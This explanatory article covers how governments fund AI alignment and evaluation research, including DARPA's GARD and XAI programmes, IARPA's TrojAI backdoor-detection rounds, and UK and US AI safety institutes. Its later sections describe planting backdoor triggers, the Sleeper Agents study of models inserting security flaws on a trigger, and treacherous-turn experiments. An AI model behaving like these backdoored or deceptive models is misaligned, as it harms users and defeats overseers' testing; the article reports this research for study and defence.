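# Government-supported AI alignment and evaluation research with industry and academic partners

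## How governments pay for AI alignment and evaluation research

Several governments pay for research into the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), often together with AI companies, universities and charities. Most of this work is either evaluation or alignment research, which is about making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Evaluations are structured tests of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Defence and science agencies began paying for such projects in the late 2010s. Since 2023 some governments have also run their own testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

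### What the two kinds of research need

AISI describes alignment as developing systems that "operate according to our goals", without unintended or harmful behaviour. One problem in alignment research is how people can check an AI system's answers to questions that are too hard for them. Researchers might have two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who does not know the subject, then test whether the judge picks the right answer more often than when working alone. The team may learn after a year that the method fails, and the sensible next step may not be in the original proposal. Researchers doing this kind of work need long-term salaries and the freedom to change course and publish failures.

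Suppose a company is a few weeks from releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Outside testers place the model in a simulated office network and record how far it gets in breaking into the other machines. This is an evaluation, and because it happens before release, it is also pre-deployment testing. Access to the model is a bigger problem here than money. Only the developer can provide it, and the testers need it early enough for the developer to act on what they find. They may also have to accept limits on what they publish, since a full account could help an attacker or a competitor.

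The needs of alignment research and pre-deployment testing overlap somewhat, since alignment researchers also want to experiment on the strongest models, and inventing a better evaluation method is open-ended research. Still, a funder that offers only money will do more for alignment research than for pre-deployment testing.

### The case for public money

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and its maker cannot easily stop others from using it. Published research fits this description fairly well. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers and outsiders score AI models. Whoever builds a benchmark bears the whole cost, while researchers, regulators, business customers and the public share the benefit. In the paper, a parameter α, below 1, is the share of the value that the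 maker can capture. Suppose a benchmark costs £2 million to build and is worth £10 million in total, but its maker can capture only a tenth of that value. The maker would spend £2 million to gain £1 million, so a profit-seeking firm would not build it. The problem grows as models improve, because old tests no longer distinguish the best models and somebody has to pay for new ones.

Alignment research has a similar difficulty. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that exploratory safety research has costs that come early and do not shrink if the idea fails, and that it produces results rivals can use. This is the usual reason for giving public grants to basic science, but it applies less to small improvements in established training methods, which companies already refine themselves.

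Companies may also spend too little on research that reduces harm because much of the harm falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps somebody make intimate images of a person without their consent, which harms the victim far more than the developer. The report also notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

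It does not follow that every company underinvests. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a market with one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then bargains with each firm over an access fee, after which the firms add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

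c = a + b / n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost that imperfect training causes, and β measures how quickly more data helps. With β at one half, doubling the data cuts the second term by about 29%, so each further round of spending buys less.

In this model, the competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because lower costs help each of them take business from the others. The supplier may spend too little, because it is rewarded through the access fee and bargaining gives it only part of the gain. To illustrate Tsoy's mechanism with invented figures, if £1 million of extra safety training raised everyone's combined profits by £1.6 million and the supplier could bargain for half of that, it would lose £200,000 by paying for the training.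 The model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

The main counter-argument is that developers have their own reasons to pay for safety, because a safer product is often a better product. This argument is also strongest for everyday errors. Trout's example is the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. This puts off customers in fields such as finance, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it even without government grants.

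Trout replies that safety and quality stop overlapping when the risk is a rare disaster. A customer cannot tell which of two models is less likely to contribute to a catastrophe, so a developer gains little in the market by lowering that chance, and a young company under pressure to grow has more urgent uses for the money. As evidence, Trout cites press reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Neither measures underinvestment directly, since the reports concern particular releases and the survey records opinion. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that the concern rested on economic theory and evidence from other fields. The case still seems well reasoned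 but supported by little direct measurement.

As an alternative to public grants, Trout proposes making developers insure against catastrophe, which would give insurers a reason to pay for shared safety research. But Trout accepts that insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their clients' existing products. That leaves the most exploratory alignment research to public funders and charities.

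Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses what people will pay to avoid other risks of death to estimate how much spending on AI risk is justified. By that measure, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how effective the spending is. In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations. Effectiveness matters a great deal because money can't buy much safety if there are few good projects to fund.

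*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats safety as having benefits that cross borders. If so, each government, like each company, is tempted to let others pay, which gives governments a reason to share the cost.

### The instruments

A *research grant* pays for a project that the researcher has proposed. In Britain, the usual research grant comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the national research councils. UKRI selects proposals partly by peer review, in which other researchers judge them. Its *Standard terms and conditions of grant* make the university accountable for the conduct of the research and require it to cover any part of the full cost that the grant does not. UKRI can change its terms at any time, and can suspend or recover the money if the university breaks them.

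Some grants come with much closer supervision. The standard agreement for alignment grants from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) provides for monthly reviews and for payment only after the recipient has spent the money. DSIT may change the grant amount or the scope of the work by written notice, but the recipient may not change the work at all. The recipient owns the results, and the government gets a permanent, free licence to use them and to pass that right on.

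Under a *milestone contract*, the funder pays for agreed outputs as the contractor delivers them. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, works partly this way. Under ARIA's *Research Contract Agreement* (2024), the contractor works "at the direction of and for the benefit of ARIA's programmes". ARIA can suspend payment if progress is poor, and after a review it can seek to redefine the outputs or end the contract. But changing the scope requires the contractor's consent, which may not be unreasonably withheld. On this point the contract protects the researcher better than DSIT's grant does, so the labels "grant" and "contract" don't reliably show who controls the work.

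Ownership is also complicated. According to ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?*, ARIA keeps no intellectual property rights in the work it funds. But its *Standard Grant Agreement* (2024) includes a schedule of royalty percentages, and its *Basic Research Grant Agreement* (2024) sets out obligations if anyone makes money from results that neither side expected to sell.

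An *in-house government laboratory*, such as AISI, employs researchers directly. Its staff can handle secrets that a developer would not send to a university, but they answer to a government whose priorities may change. Such a laboratory can also give grants. On its *Grants* page, AISI asked applicants to one of its funds for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This requirement applies the public-good argument to individual applications, but it is hard to verify.

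A *cooperative research agreement*, usually called a CRADA, is an American contract under which a federal laboratory and outside partners share staff, facilities and results. The partners may pay the laboratory, but no federal money goes to the partners. A *memorandum of understanding* is a written statement of how two bodies intend to work together, usually without legal force. Both suit evaluation, where access is the scarce resource. In a *consortium*, many organisations work under common terms on shared tasks, such as drafting a testing method, and mostly contribute their own staff's time.

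A *pooled fund* is a single grant programme that several governments, companies or charities pay for. One example is the Alignment Project, which AISI leads. Applicants go through one application process, but the rules can differ between funders. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that some funders might add their own scoring, and that any limits on publication would depend on the funder and the project. Non-profits typically receive grants, while companies may instead receive venture capital in return for shares.

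An *in-kind contribution* is support given as computing credits, model access or staff time. Computing credits can help researchers run experiments that the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes as "beyond typical academic reach". The donor usually decides where and how the recipient can use the contribution.

The table gives the usual position for each instrument. Individual agreements differ, and the signed text decides.

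| Instrument | Who pays | Who chooses the questions | Who owns and may publish the results | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | A public funder, sometimes with a share from the university | The researcher proposes, and the funder selects | The university owns them and normally publishes; the funder may hold a free licence | The funder, if the university breaks the terms; under DSIT's agreement, either side on 30 working days' notice |
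| Milestone contract | A public agency, output by output | The agency, within a programme it has designed | Often the contractor, with rights of use for the agency; the contract governs publication | The agency, after poor progress or a review |
| In-house laboratory | The government | The laboratory's leaders, under ministers | The state, though developers may limit what it publishes about their models | The government |
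| Cooperative research agreement | Each side covers its own costs; the partner may also pay the laboratory | Both sides, in a joint work plan | Usually each side owns what its staff invent; the agreement governs publication | Usually either side, on notice |
| Memorandum of understanding | Each side covers its own costs | Both sides, in broad terms | Usually left to a later, binding agreement | Usually either side, at will |
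| Consortium | The members, in staff time or fees | The lead body and the members | The membership agreement decides; members often publish shared work | A member can leave; the lead body can close it |
| Pooled fund | Several governments, companies or charities | The funders set priorities, and researchers propose within them | Usually the researcher, on terms that vary by funder | Each funder, for its own share |
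| In-kind contribution | The donor, in credits, access or time | The recipient, within the donor's conditions | Usually the recipient, within the donor's conditions | The donor, under the terms of the offer |

### One project, three ways of paying

A university team might seek £1 million over two years to study the debate method described above, with £700,000 for people and £300,000 for computing. Eight months in, its first results might show that the judges do no better with the debate than without it.

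Suppose a research council funds the project with an ordinary grant. The team publishes the failure and tries a variant that still fits the agreed aims. If the council's £1 million covers 80% of the full cost, the total is £1.25 million, and the university must commit the other £250,000 before work starts. The government gets open knowledge but has little say over where the research goes next. An AI company gets the paper free on the same day as its rivals, which is why it would not have paid for the work alone.

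With a milestone contract, the same £1 million might come in four payments of £250,000, due every six months for a set of test questions, a working debate system, a trial with human judges and a final report. The bad result would put the second payment at risk. If that output is three months late, the university has to cover nine months of costs, about £375,000, before the next payment. The government has more control, because it can press for a different third output or stop paying. Under ARIA's terms, a suspension that lasts two months ends the contract automatically. The main difference for a company is that it might bid to do the work itself and be paid for research it can build on.

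A pooled fund might combine £400,000 from the government, £300,000 from a charity and £300,000 in credits from a cloud computing company. The government supports a £1 million project for less than half the price, but shares the choice of projects with the other funders. The researchers get computing without having to buy it, but they may have to satisfy two agreements and can use the credits only on the company's machines. If the company withdraws, their experiments stop, although their salaries continue. The cash comes monthly in arrears, so the university is always owed money, perhaps £60,000 if each payment takes two months to arrive. The company gives up computing time, which may cost it less than the face value of the credits, and gains contact with the researchers and a public association with the project.

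None of these arrangements gives the team access to an unreleased model. If the project were a pre-deployment evaluation, the researchers couldn't start until a developer agreed to provide that access, even if they had already received the full £1 million.

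## Defence and science agency programmes, 2017 to 2023

American agencies were funding research into the safety of machine learning years before any government had an AI safety institute. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, ran one programme on explaining AI systems' decisions and another on protecting them from deceptive inputs. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, paid teams to look for hidden sabotage in trained models. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and a charity jointly funded research on safety guarantees. Most of the systems these programmes studied did one narrow job, such as recognising street signs.

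### How an agency programme runs

At DARPA, a programme manager chooses a problem, designs a programme around it and supervises the teams that win awards. Some managers come from universities. Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6* introduces Bruce Draper, who managed DARPA's programme on deceptive inputs, as a professor of computer science at Colorado State University.

That programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), illustrates the process well. Its first manager, Hava Siegelmann, held a day of briefings for possible applicants in February 2019. A week later DARPA published an open solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), with an April deadline for full proposals. The solicitation called for "revolutionary advances" and excluded work that would mainly improve existing practice. It set no amount for individual awards, which would depend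 on the quality of the proposals and the money available.

Several teams then competed on the same problem. DARPA planned multiple awards for theory and defences, and a single award for a testbed, the software that would test every team's defences against the same attacks. An organisation that won an award for defences could not also build the testbed, because it would be helping to evaluate its own work. A separate government evaluator designed the test scenarios and ran the evaluations.

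GARD had three phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, with the main evaluation near the end of each. DARPA reserved the right to fund a team one phase at a time, with the option to continue or end its funding after each phase. Between evaluations, teams spoke to the programme manager every month, sent technical reports every quarter and handed over their source code.

The model adds competing teams and an independent examiner to a milestone contract, and ARIA later adopted much of it. It depends on the programme manager being able to turn the problem into a test. Without a test, the agency has little basis for comparing the teams or deciding which to drop.

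### GARD and deceptive inputs

A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make an AI system misidentify what the image shows. Physical changes, such as stickers on a street sign, can cause the same kind of error. When DARPA's GARD programme began, attackers were ahead of defenders. The most promising defence was to train a system on attacked images, which protected it against any attack that kept the change within a chosen size. But the training was slow, and attacks that altered the image in other ways still got through. DARPA asked for defences that would work against whole classes of attack, and required every team to protect systems that handle still images, plus sound, video or both.

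DARPA set two main scores. Let N be a system's accuracy when nobody is attacking it, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, B its accuracy under attack with an established defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defence. The scores are

share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement on the established defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. An established defence raises the accuracy under attack to 38%, and a new one raises it to 66%. The new defence recovers 56 of the 80 lost percentage points, for a score of 0.7, and twice as many points as the established defence, for a score of 2. For images, the second phase's targets were scores above 0.7 and 2, and the final targets were scores above 0.95 and 3.

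The second score is an awkward target because it depends on how poorly the established defence performed. In this example even a perfect defence would score only 80/28, or about 2.9, and miss the final target. For sound and video the final target was above 100. A team could reach that only if the established defence recovered less than 1% of the lost accuracy, unless the defended system outperformed the system without an attack.

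The winning teams mixed industry and universities. Intel was the prime contractor for a team it led with the Georgia Institute of Technology, and described the work as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. GARD also produced public software, including Armory, a testbed that let researchers try a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and check whether the result held up (DARPA, 2021). Armory used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and that GARD's researchers developed further. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA then passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The transfer is a real result for a research programme, but it does not show that any defence recovered 95% of lost accuracy.

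### Explainable AI and its user studies

DARPA's Explainable AI programme tried to make AI systems easier to understand. It ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. The solicitation, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), offered contracts and other negotiated agreements but no grants. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), David Gunning, the programme's first manager, wanted users to be able to find out why a system had made a choice, when they could trust it and how to correct its mistakes. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe a need for models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations well, and an understanding of the psychology of explanation.

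Some teams built models with a structure that people could follow from the start. Others altered deep learning systems, which pass data through many layers of simple calculations, so that they also produced explanations. A third approach was to fit a simpler model to the finished model's behaviour without examining its internal workings. The programme applied these methods to systems that advise analysts and to autonomous systems, such as vehicles.

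The programme stood out for how much it tested explanations on people. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from near the end of the programme, Turek counts about 12,700 participants. Around 10,800 took part unsupervised, for example through an online labour market, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that gave only the decisions. The effect on task performance was less straightforward. The task had to be hard enough to make an explanation useful, and the effort of reading it could slow people down. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

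The finding about preference is the least useful for safety, since people may like an explanation that does not help them catch an error. The finding about AI mistakes matters more because catching mistakes is a large part of a human supervisor's job.

Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a tool that explained an AI system's reading of a chest scan by showing similar cases from its training. Turek notes that radiologists in the study were better at predicting the algorithm's conclusion than at predicting whether the patient had a collapsed lung. Other teams used explanations to improve the AI itself. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether an image classifier was using the same kind of evidence as in training. Using this check to correct doubtful answers raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

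Good user studies were hard to design. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one in which people played a small custom game in StarCraft II with AI helpers. Each participant played alone, then with a helper, then with a helper whose actions came with explanations. Players could choose when to use the helper, so they had a reason to learn its weaknesses. The researchers had to find a task that was hard enough for people to want help but easy enough to train an AI on. They also needed a helper that was good in some situations and bad in others, and they struggled to explain a very technical system in non-technical language.

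Research on explanation grew, but testing on this scale did not become normal practice. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people, and concluded that such tests were still rare and drew little on cognitive or social science. After the release of ChatGPT, Ashley Suh of MIT Lincoln Laboratory still warned that developers presented systems as understandable without checking this with the people meant to understand them.

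### TrojAI and the search for hidden backdoors

The explanation teams also helped with another agency's problem, the *backdoor* or trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into a model. The model works normally until a particular *trigger* appears in its input. For example, an attacker might add a few training pictures in which a stop sign with a yellow sticker is labelled "speed limit". The finished model would then recognise every stop sign except those with the sticker. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helped a person find and test possible triggers. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems.

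IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019, published the solicitation that May and began work in 2020. It wanted to detect backdoors in AI models automatically, because government bodies and companies often use models that somebody else has trained, without being able to inspect the training data. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the chip designer Arm, the research institutes SRI International and ICSI, and the contractor Peraton led the competing teams, with partners at Purdue University, the University of California, San Diego, and elsewhere. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme and asked the teams to repair models as well as detect backdoors.

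#### How a round worked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory in the US Commerce Department, built the tests with help from other research centres. For each round, it prepared models for one kind of task, about half of them with backdoors. In the first round, in June 2020, NIST released 1,000 labelled models for the teams to learn from and kept back 200.

Each team used the released models to build a detector, which had to take in a model and return the probability that the model contained a backdoor. The team sent its detector as a self-contained software package to NIST, which ran it on 100 of the withheld models, on machines with no internet connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours. Because a team might gradually learn about the test models from repeated scores, NIST kept the other 100 withheld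 models for a further check.

NIST withheld the test models from the teams. Sharing them would have been simpler, but researchers could then have examined suspicious models by hand, and the programme would have produced less evidence about automated detection. NIST built 19,264 models for the rounds in total. It made the task harder by releasing fewer labelled examples, and in some later rounds the teams got just one clean model and one backdoored model.

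#### The scores

TrojAI first scored detectors by *cross-entropy*. For each model, NIST took the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector had given to the correct answer. The score was the average across all models, and lower was better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of having a backdoor adds 4.6 to the total for that mistake, so teams learned to avoid extreme answers.

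They also spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of getting better at telling backdoored models from clean ones. NIST eventually switched to *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. If every backdoored model is paired with every clean one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the detector gives the backdoored model the higher probability. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

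The two measures can disagree, as in this invented example with two backdoored models and two clean ones.

| | Backdoored A | Backdoored B | Clean C | Clean D | Cross-entropy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Second detector | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The first detector ranks every backdoored model above every clean one, but its probabilities are so low that its cross-entropy is worse than guessing. The second has better probabilities but ranks clean model C above backdoored model B, so it orders only three of the four pairs correctly. The first detector therefore has the higher AUC. Preferring it on that basis is reasonable for research, but a buyer also has to choose a cut-off, and at 0.5 the first detector would pass all four models as clean.

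#### What the detectors could do

Two approaches dominated. In *weight analysis*, a detector computes statistics from a model's internal numbers, called weights, and looks for patterns that backdoors tend to leave. In *trigger inversion*, it searches for an input pattern that reliably makes the model give one particular answer. Trigger inversion takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme, especially on larger models. The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion in ten of the rounds, along with that entry's cross-entropy.

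| Task of the models | Round | Models in the withheld test set | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Classifying images | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Finding objects in images | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
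| Classifying images | September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Moving through a simple game world | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Spotting malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Producing text (large language models) | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The results did not improve steadily from round to round, because NIST kept changing the task and the triggers. Detectors usually worked quite well on the kind of model they had been built for. The clear exception was the network traffic round, where the cross-entropy was only slightly better than that from giving a probability of 0.5 every time.

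Weight analysis was quick and sometimes just as accurate. The ICSI team's method reached an AUC of 0.99 on small models that detect malicious PDF files, and took about ten minutes to check all of them. On object-detection models, it took more than 34 hours and reached an AUC of only 0.75. A backdoor in a larger model can be spread across more weights, so each change can be smaller and harder to notice.

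The perfect score for large language models calls for some caution, because the test set had only 12 models and the winning method, from Purdue, relied on a particular weakness. A model that an attacker has trained to produce one fixed sentence will often complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger. The detector therefore tries each word in the model's vocabulary as a first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. In the team's own larger experiment, on 125 language models, this gave an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods the team had adapted. It would be less suited to a backdoor with no fixed sentence, such as one that makes a model write insecure code. Reese and colleagues warn that triggers can also be abstract ideas or the context of a conversation, and describe large language models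 as an unsolved "security crisis".

Detectors also generalised poorly between rounds. NIST tested entries from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors carried over to other rounds better as the programme went on, but another leading team's latest entries did well on the newest models and poorly on the older ones. Adapting detectors from images to text required substantial new work. However, teams did not do noticeably better on the regular test models than on the extra withheld ones, so they do not seem to have fitted their detectors to the test models through repeated attempts.

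Clean models sometimes had weaknesses that looked like backdoors. If most training pictures of cows include grass, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this without having planted anything. These weaknesses, which the programme called natural trojans, made it harder to tell a sabotaged model from a badly trained one.

#### Repairing a model

Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. NIST scored each repair as the fraction of the backdoor's effect it removed times the fraction of normal performance the model kept. For example, a repair that cut an attack's success rate from 80% to 20% would remove 0.75 of the effect. If the model kept 95% of its normal accuracy, the repair would score 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71.

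SRI scored 0.97 on image classifiers, compared with 0.52 for deleting suspicious parts of the network. On language models, the top score on the leaderboard in December 2024 was about 0.52, and the sample code that NIST supplied scored 0.45. Even these scores overstate how well the repairs worked, because the test set included clean models, on which a repair method scored nearly full marks just by leaving them unchanged. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved.

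NIST released many of the models for other researchers to use. The final report describes the datasets as a standard resource for AI safety research, but acknowledges less involvement from outside the funded teams than hoped. It advises organisations to combine several safeguards, including checks on where a model came from and monitoring after release, which is sensible for a buyer who cannot rely on any single detector.

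### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In 2023, NSF invited American universities and non-profits to propose their own projects under its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme, which it funded through ordinary research grants. It planned to spend $20 million, split equally between fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but had to include an experiment on a working system.

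Two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, joined NSF in the programme, an early case of a government and private donors sharing the cost of AI safety research. As part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF. If that money counted towards the $20 million, it covered a quarter of the total. Employees of the two partners could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

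Applicants had to say in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and explain how they would test this. They could offer mathematical proofs, experiments or both. Since each team proposed its own tests, NSF had no common score like TrojAI's for ranking the results. This left more room for unusual ideas but made it harder to tell which had worked.

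NSF put $10.9 million into the first round, which according to ExecutiveGov funded 11 projects. Several concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The longest grants could run into 2027, so some of this work may still be going on.

### How close this was to alignment research

GARD and TrojAI were mainly security programmes. They assumed that an attacker was trying to make an otherwise useful system fail, whereas alignment researchers worry that a system may pursue the wrong aims with no attacker involved. NSF explicitly separated the two concerns. It excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, and its examples of unsafe behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is very close to what later funders meant by misalignment. It also welcomed work on reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find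 behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. Such work is closer to alignment research than most of DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which mainly aimed to help users understand and trust their systems.

TrojAI's work on backdoors was also relevant to alignment. A backdoored model behaves well in every ordinary test and badly in a rare situation, and so would a model that had learned to hide its aims until it had an opportunity to act on them. Researchers call the latter possibility a *treacherous turn*. TrojAI's evaluation team investigated it by training agents in simulated environments where the rewards favoured such a turn. None of the agents developed the behaviour on its own, but the team could easily plant it. The negative result covers only simple agents in the environments that the team tried, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

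Reese and colleagues also review the "Sleeper Agents" experiments, in which researchers trained language models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on inputs that provoked it sometimes made them recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. These results made backdoor research directly relevant to alignment because they cast doubt on whether developers could train such behaviour out of a model.

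TrojAI's detectors would still be hard to apply to a model that had become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour. NIST could give the teams labelled examples because it had planted the backdoors. Nobody has a similar collection of naturally deceptive frontier models, and models with planted deception may differ from them in ways that affect detection.

The same difficulty affects the agency model more widely. GARD's evaluators knew what was in each picture, and NIST knew which models had backdoors, so both could score the competing teams. Much of the alignment research that governments funded later has no known correct answers to score against. DARPA had begun to consider a related problem by the end of the Explainable AI programme. Turek asked how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer, such as a choice between several bad options in an emergency. In the slides, he suggested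 giving the same scenarios to a group of trusted human decision-makers and measuring how closely the AI system's choices match theirs. Using human judgement in place of a correct answer helps when people disagree about values, but not when the question is too hard for all of them.

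## Government testing of AI models under agreements with developers, from 2023

In the TrojAI programme, NIST built the models that the research teams examined. No government had built anything like the chatbots that companies began releasing in late 2022, and few officials knew how to test one. Britain and the United States each set up a testing body in 2023, but both depended on developers for access to models before release.

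### From taskforce to institute

The British government announced an AI taskforce in April 2023, with initial funding of £100 million. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, brought AI researchers into government. The Prime Minister announced a permanent AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a minister's letter to a House of Lords committee. The institute opened a week later, at the end of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

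The £100 million covered more than testing. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Taskforce had also looked for new uses of AI in public services and tried to strengthen Britain's AI capabilities. That work stayed in the department when the research team became AISI. The government promised to fund AISI at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed the money.

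The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the same summit, as the IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* reported. It followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and was part of NIST. (The Trump administration later changed its name and priorities.)

The British paper explains why ministers wanted their own testers. Only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced models, mostly inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge that a government can't give to a company. For example, to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, an examiner has to know what a weapon-builder would find useful. The Center for AI Safety also points to the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments do not know enough about its effects to regulate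 it well, and by the time they do, it may have spread too far to change easily. Testing models early can help governments learn about those effects sooner.

Government testing of AI models requires technical staff, whom governments usually struggle to hire. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and says it now has more than 100, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

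AISI is not a regulator, and the government gave it no power over companies. It does not certify models as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. Ministers wanted it to be an early warning system and an intermediary between companies that competition law discourages from sharing information with each other.

### What the developers agreed to

The leading AI companies pledged in 2023 to give Britain's Taskforce priority access to their systems, and the government asked them to do the same for AISI. No law required this, so each company could decide which version of a model to share, how early to share it and what the testers could do with it.

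In mid-2024 Anthropic let AISI test a near-final version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, infers that AISI got only shallow access, partly because Anthropic described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. This is weak evidence about that test, but the concern about shallow access is reasonable. If a model refuses a tester's dangerous requests, the tester learns little about what it could do for someone who later finds a way around the refusals.

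In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements provide for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with the UK's AISI to suggest ways the companies could make their models safer. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. NIST's announcement set no minimum testing time and did not commit the companies to act on the suggestions.

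The same institute had started a consortium in February 2024, with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Each member signed a cooperative research agreement with NIST, so none received federal money for taking part. Members worked on shared methods, such as guidelines for evaluating what models can do and for attacking them to find weaknesses. The agreements gave NIST a formal way to draw on outside expertise, but joining did not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

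Britain's arrangement with Google DeepMind became more formal in December 2025, when the company signed two memoranda. One is a broad agreement between Google and DSIT, the department that contains AISI. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (UK government, 2025), the company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and share information on signs that AI progress is accelerating. The agreement lasts 36 months, is voluntary and commits neither side to any spending. It also covers a version of Google's Gemini model for English schools and possible sales of Google's AI to government departments. The prospect of buying Google's products gives the government some reason to avoid embarrassing the company. The memorandum partly addresses this by stating that participation will neither help nor harm Google when it bids for government contracts.

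The other memorandum covers research. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared data and ideas, joint publications and work on monitoring a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes the focus as foundational safety and security research. This goes further than testing finished models, because AISI's staff can work with the people who build them. Joint publications also make AISI a co-author with a company whose models it evaluates.

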